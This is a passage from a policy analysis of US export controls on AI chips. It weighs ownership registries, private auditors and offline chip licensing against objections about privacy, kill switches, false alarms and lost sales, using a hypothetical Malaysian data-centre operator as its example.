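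Avellar and Grunewald published their paper before BIS restricted large rentals to Chinese groups in November 2026, so they treated this check as a future measure. It is useful now because, if the Shenzhen company took over Meranti Compute and began running its own programs there, the logs could show a large new customer or a large amount of work that nobody had paid for.

### Private auditors

BIS doesn't have enough staff to make most of these checks itself, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. They would have the auditors mostly count chips and review exporters' paperwork, but an auditor could also examine the owners.

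Once a year, an accredited firm could visit Meranti Compute, test a sample of its chips, and read its share register, board minutes, loan agreements and largest customer contracts. The firm could then sign a statement about who controls the company, and BIS could record the result in the registry. These audits would raise the chance that a check reveals a concealed change. In the earlier detection model, that chance mattered as much as the number of checks.

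The price of audits would be reasonable for large operators. If an annual audit cost $100,000, it would add about 0.04 percent a year to the cost of $240 million of chips. For a company with 100 chips, the same fee would be more than 3 percent of the chips' cost each year, so BIS should exempt small holders or audit them less often.

Auditors have a conflict of interest if the companies they examine choose and pay them, because an auditor that keeps finding hidden owners may lose clients. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to companies, changing them every few years and repeating some audits itself. It would also need auditors with local knowledge, because someone who has worked in Johor for years is more likely to recognise a nominee than an accountant visiting from Virginia.

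Even a careful auditor can't find an unwritten agreement. But a new owner usually wants something from the company, such as its profits or computing power, and an auditor who can read the accounts has a fair chance of noticing where those go.

### Chips that need a renewed licence to run

None of these checks gives BIS power over an owner who needs no more American chips, and such an owner could manage for years without spare parts.

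Offline licensing could change that. A chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid digital licence, which the manufacturer or a government agency would sign for that particular chip. The licence would cover a fixed period or amount of computing. When it ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until the operator loaded a new one. The operator could load it from a file, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

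Suppose Meranti Compute's 2,000 new chips need a new licence every 90 days, and each application must include a signed statement of who controls the company. If the family sells the business on a random day, the next application is due 45 days later on average, and at most 90. If the new owner reports the purchase, BIS decides whether to renew the licence. To hide the purchase, the owner would have to lie to BIS four times a year, and would lose the chips if BIS found out.

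The licence would still depend on the statement being true. Offline licensing therefore lets BIS act on what it knows, but BIS still needs the registry and auditors to find out who the owner is.

Offline licensing is less mature than location verification. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include it, and no AI chip maker is known to sell chips with it. James Petrie argued in a 2024 design, which they cite, that a software update could add a basic version to existing chips within about a year, and that the H100 appears to have the necessary security features. He acknowledged that someone with physical access and expensive equipment might defeat it, though doing so reliably for thousands of chips would be difficult.

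A software update would be of limited use for chips that companies already own. Meranti Compute would have little reason to install software that could stop its 8,000 older chips from working, unless BIS offered something in return. The licence would work much better on new chips that come with it already installed.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, was planning a bill in May 2025 to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, Reuters reported. In November 2026 he announced plans to introduce legislation in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This requirement would be considerably stricter than the Chip Security Act.

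### Privacy, security and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is now weak for location tracking. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that they could do it, and Nvidia now requires many customers to use software with much the same purpose. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the industry's demand for proof at global scale is circular, because the technology must be deployed before anyone can provide that proof. The objection is still a good one against offline licensing, which nobody has tried on a large scale.

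**Privacy.** Companies have reason to worry about a registry because it would show how many chips each of them has and who finances them. Competitors and foreign spies would pay for that information. Location tests can reveal much less, since BIS needs to know only that a chip is outside China, not which building it is in. Some military and research sites keep their computers off the internet, and CAIS Action Fund notes that the bill would let them have audits instead. The ownership records are harder to protect because somebody would have to hold them, although BIS could limit who sees them and log every search.

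**Remote switches.** Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building a "kill switch" into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack the systems that depend on those chips. This is a strong argument against any design that lets a central computer turn off chips by command. Offline licensing has no such command, so an attacker can't stop a chip that has a valid licence just by sending it a message. But someone who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone, and an attack on the office that issues renewals could eventually stop many chips at once. Longer licences would give the office more time to recover, but would also give a new owner more time before the next renewal.

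Location tests and registries don't need a switch at all. A government that considers switches too dangerous could still adopt both.

Malaysia may not want an American agency to keep a file on the owners of Malaysian companies, or to be able to stop computers in a Malaysian hospital. BIS can reply that the terms are part of the sale and that buyers are free to refuse them. A more cooperative arrangement would leave the ownership data in Malaysia. BIS could give the Malaysian registrar the registration numbers of companies that hold many chips, and the registrar could tell BIS when one of them reported a new controlling owner, without naming the owner. BIS would then ask the company for the name. Malaysia would probably have to change its access rules to do this, but it would give up much less than by opening the whole register.

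**False alarms.** If a system tested a million chips once a day and one test in 10,000 failed for a harmless reason, such as a network fault, it would produce 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. That is about 20 times the number of end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal year 2025. Staff could remove most of these alarms by grouping them by site and ignoring chips that soon respond normally. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay tests first, then video, and inspecting only the cases that remain suspicious.

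Ownership data would also cause false alarms, for instance when a family moves its shares into a trust. Meranti Compute could clear that up with a letter, but with an operating licence, the same mistake could shut down its customers' programs. BIS would therefore need to offer a grace period and a quick way to appeal, and to process renewals much faster than ordinary export licences, which can take up to 90 days.

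**Other suppliers.** Chip companies fear that buyers will go elsewhere. China's government has also called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Suspicion alone can do damage. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

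Three technology companies told Congress that reliable verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals. The companies develop location technology and would profit from the bill, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report. Their argument is still plausible for a country such as Malaysia, where most buyers can now get new advanced chips only under a licence. An operator that can show who owns it and where its chips are should be easier to approve.

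How many buyers would leave probably depends on which measures BIS chose. Few data-centre companies would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid an annual question about their owners. A government that thought Washington could switch off its computers would have much more reason to buy slower Chinese chips.
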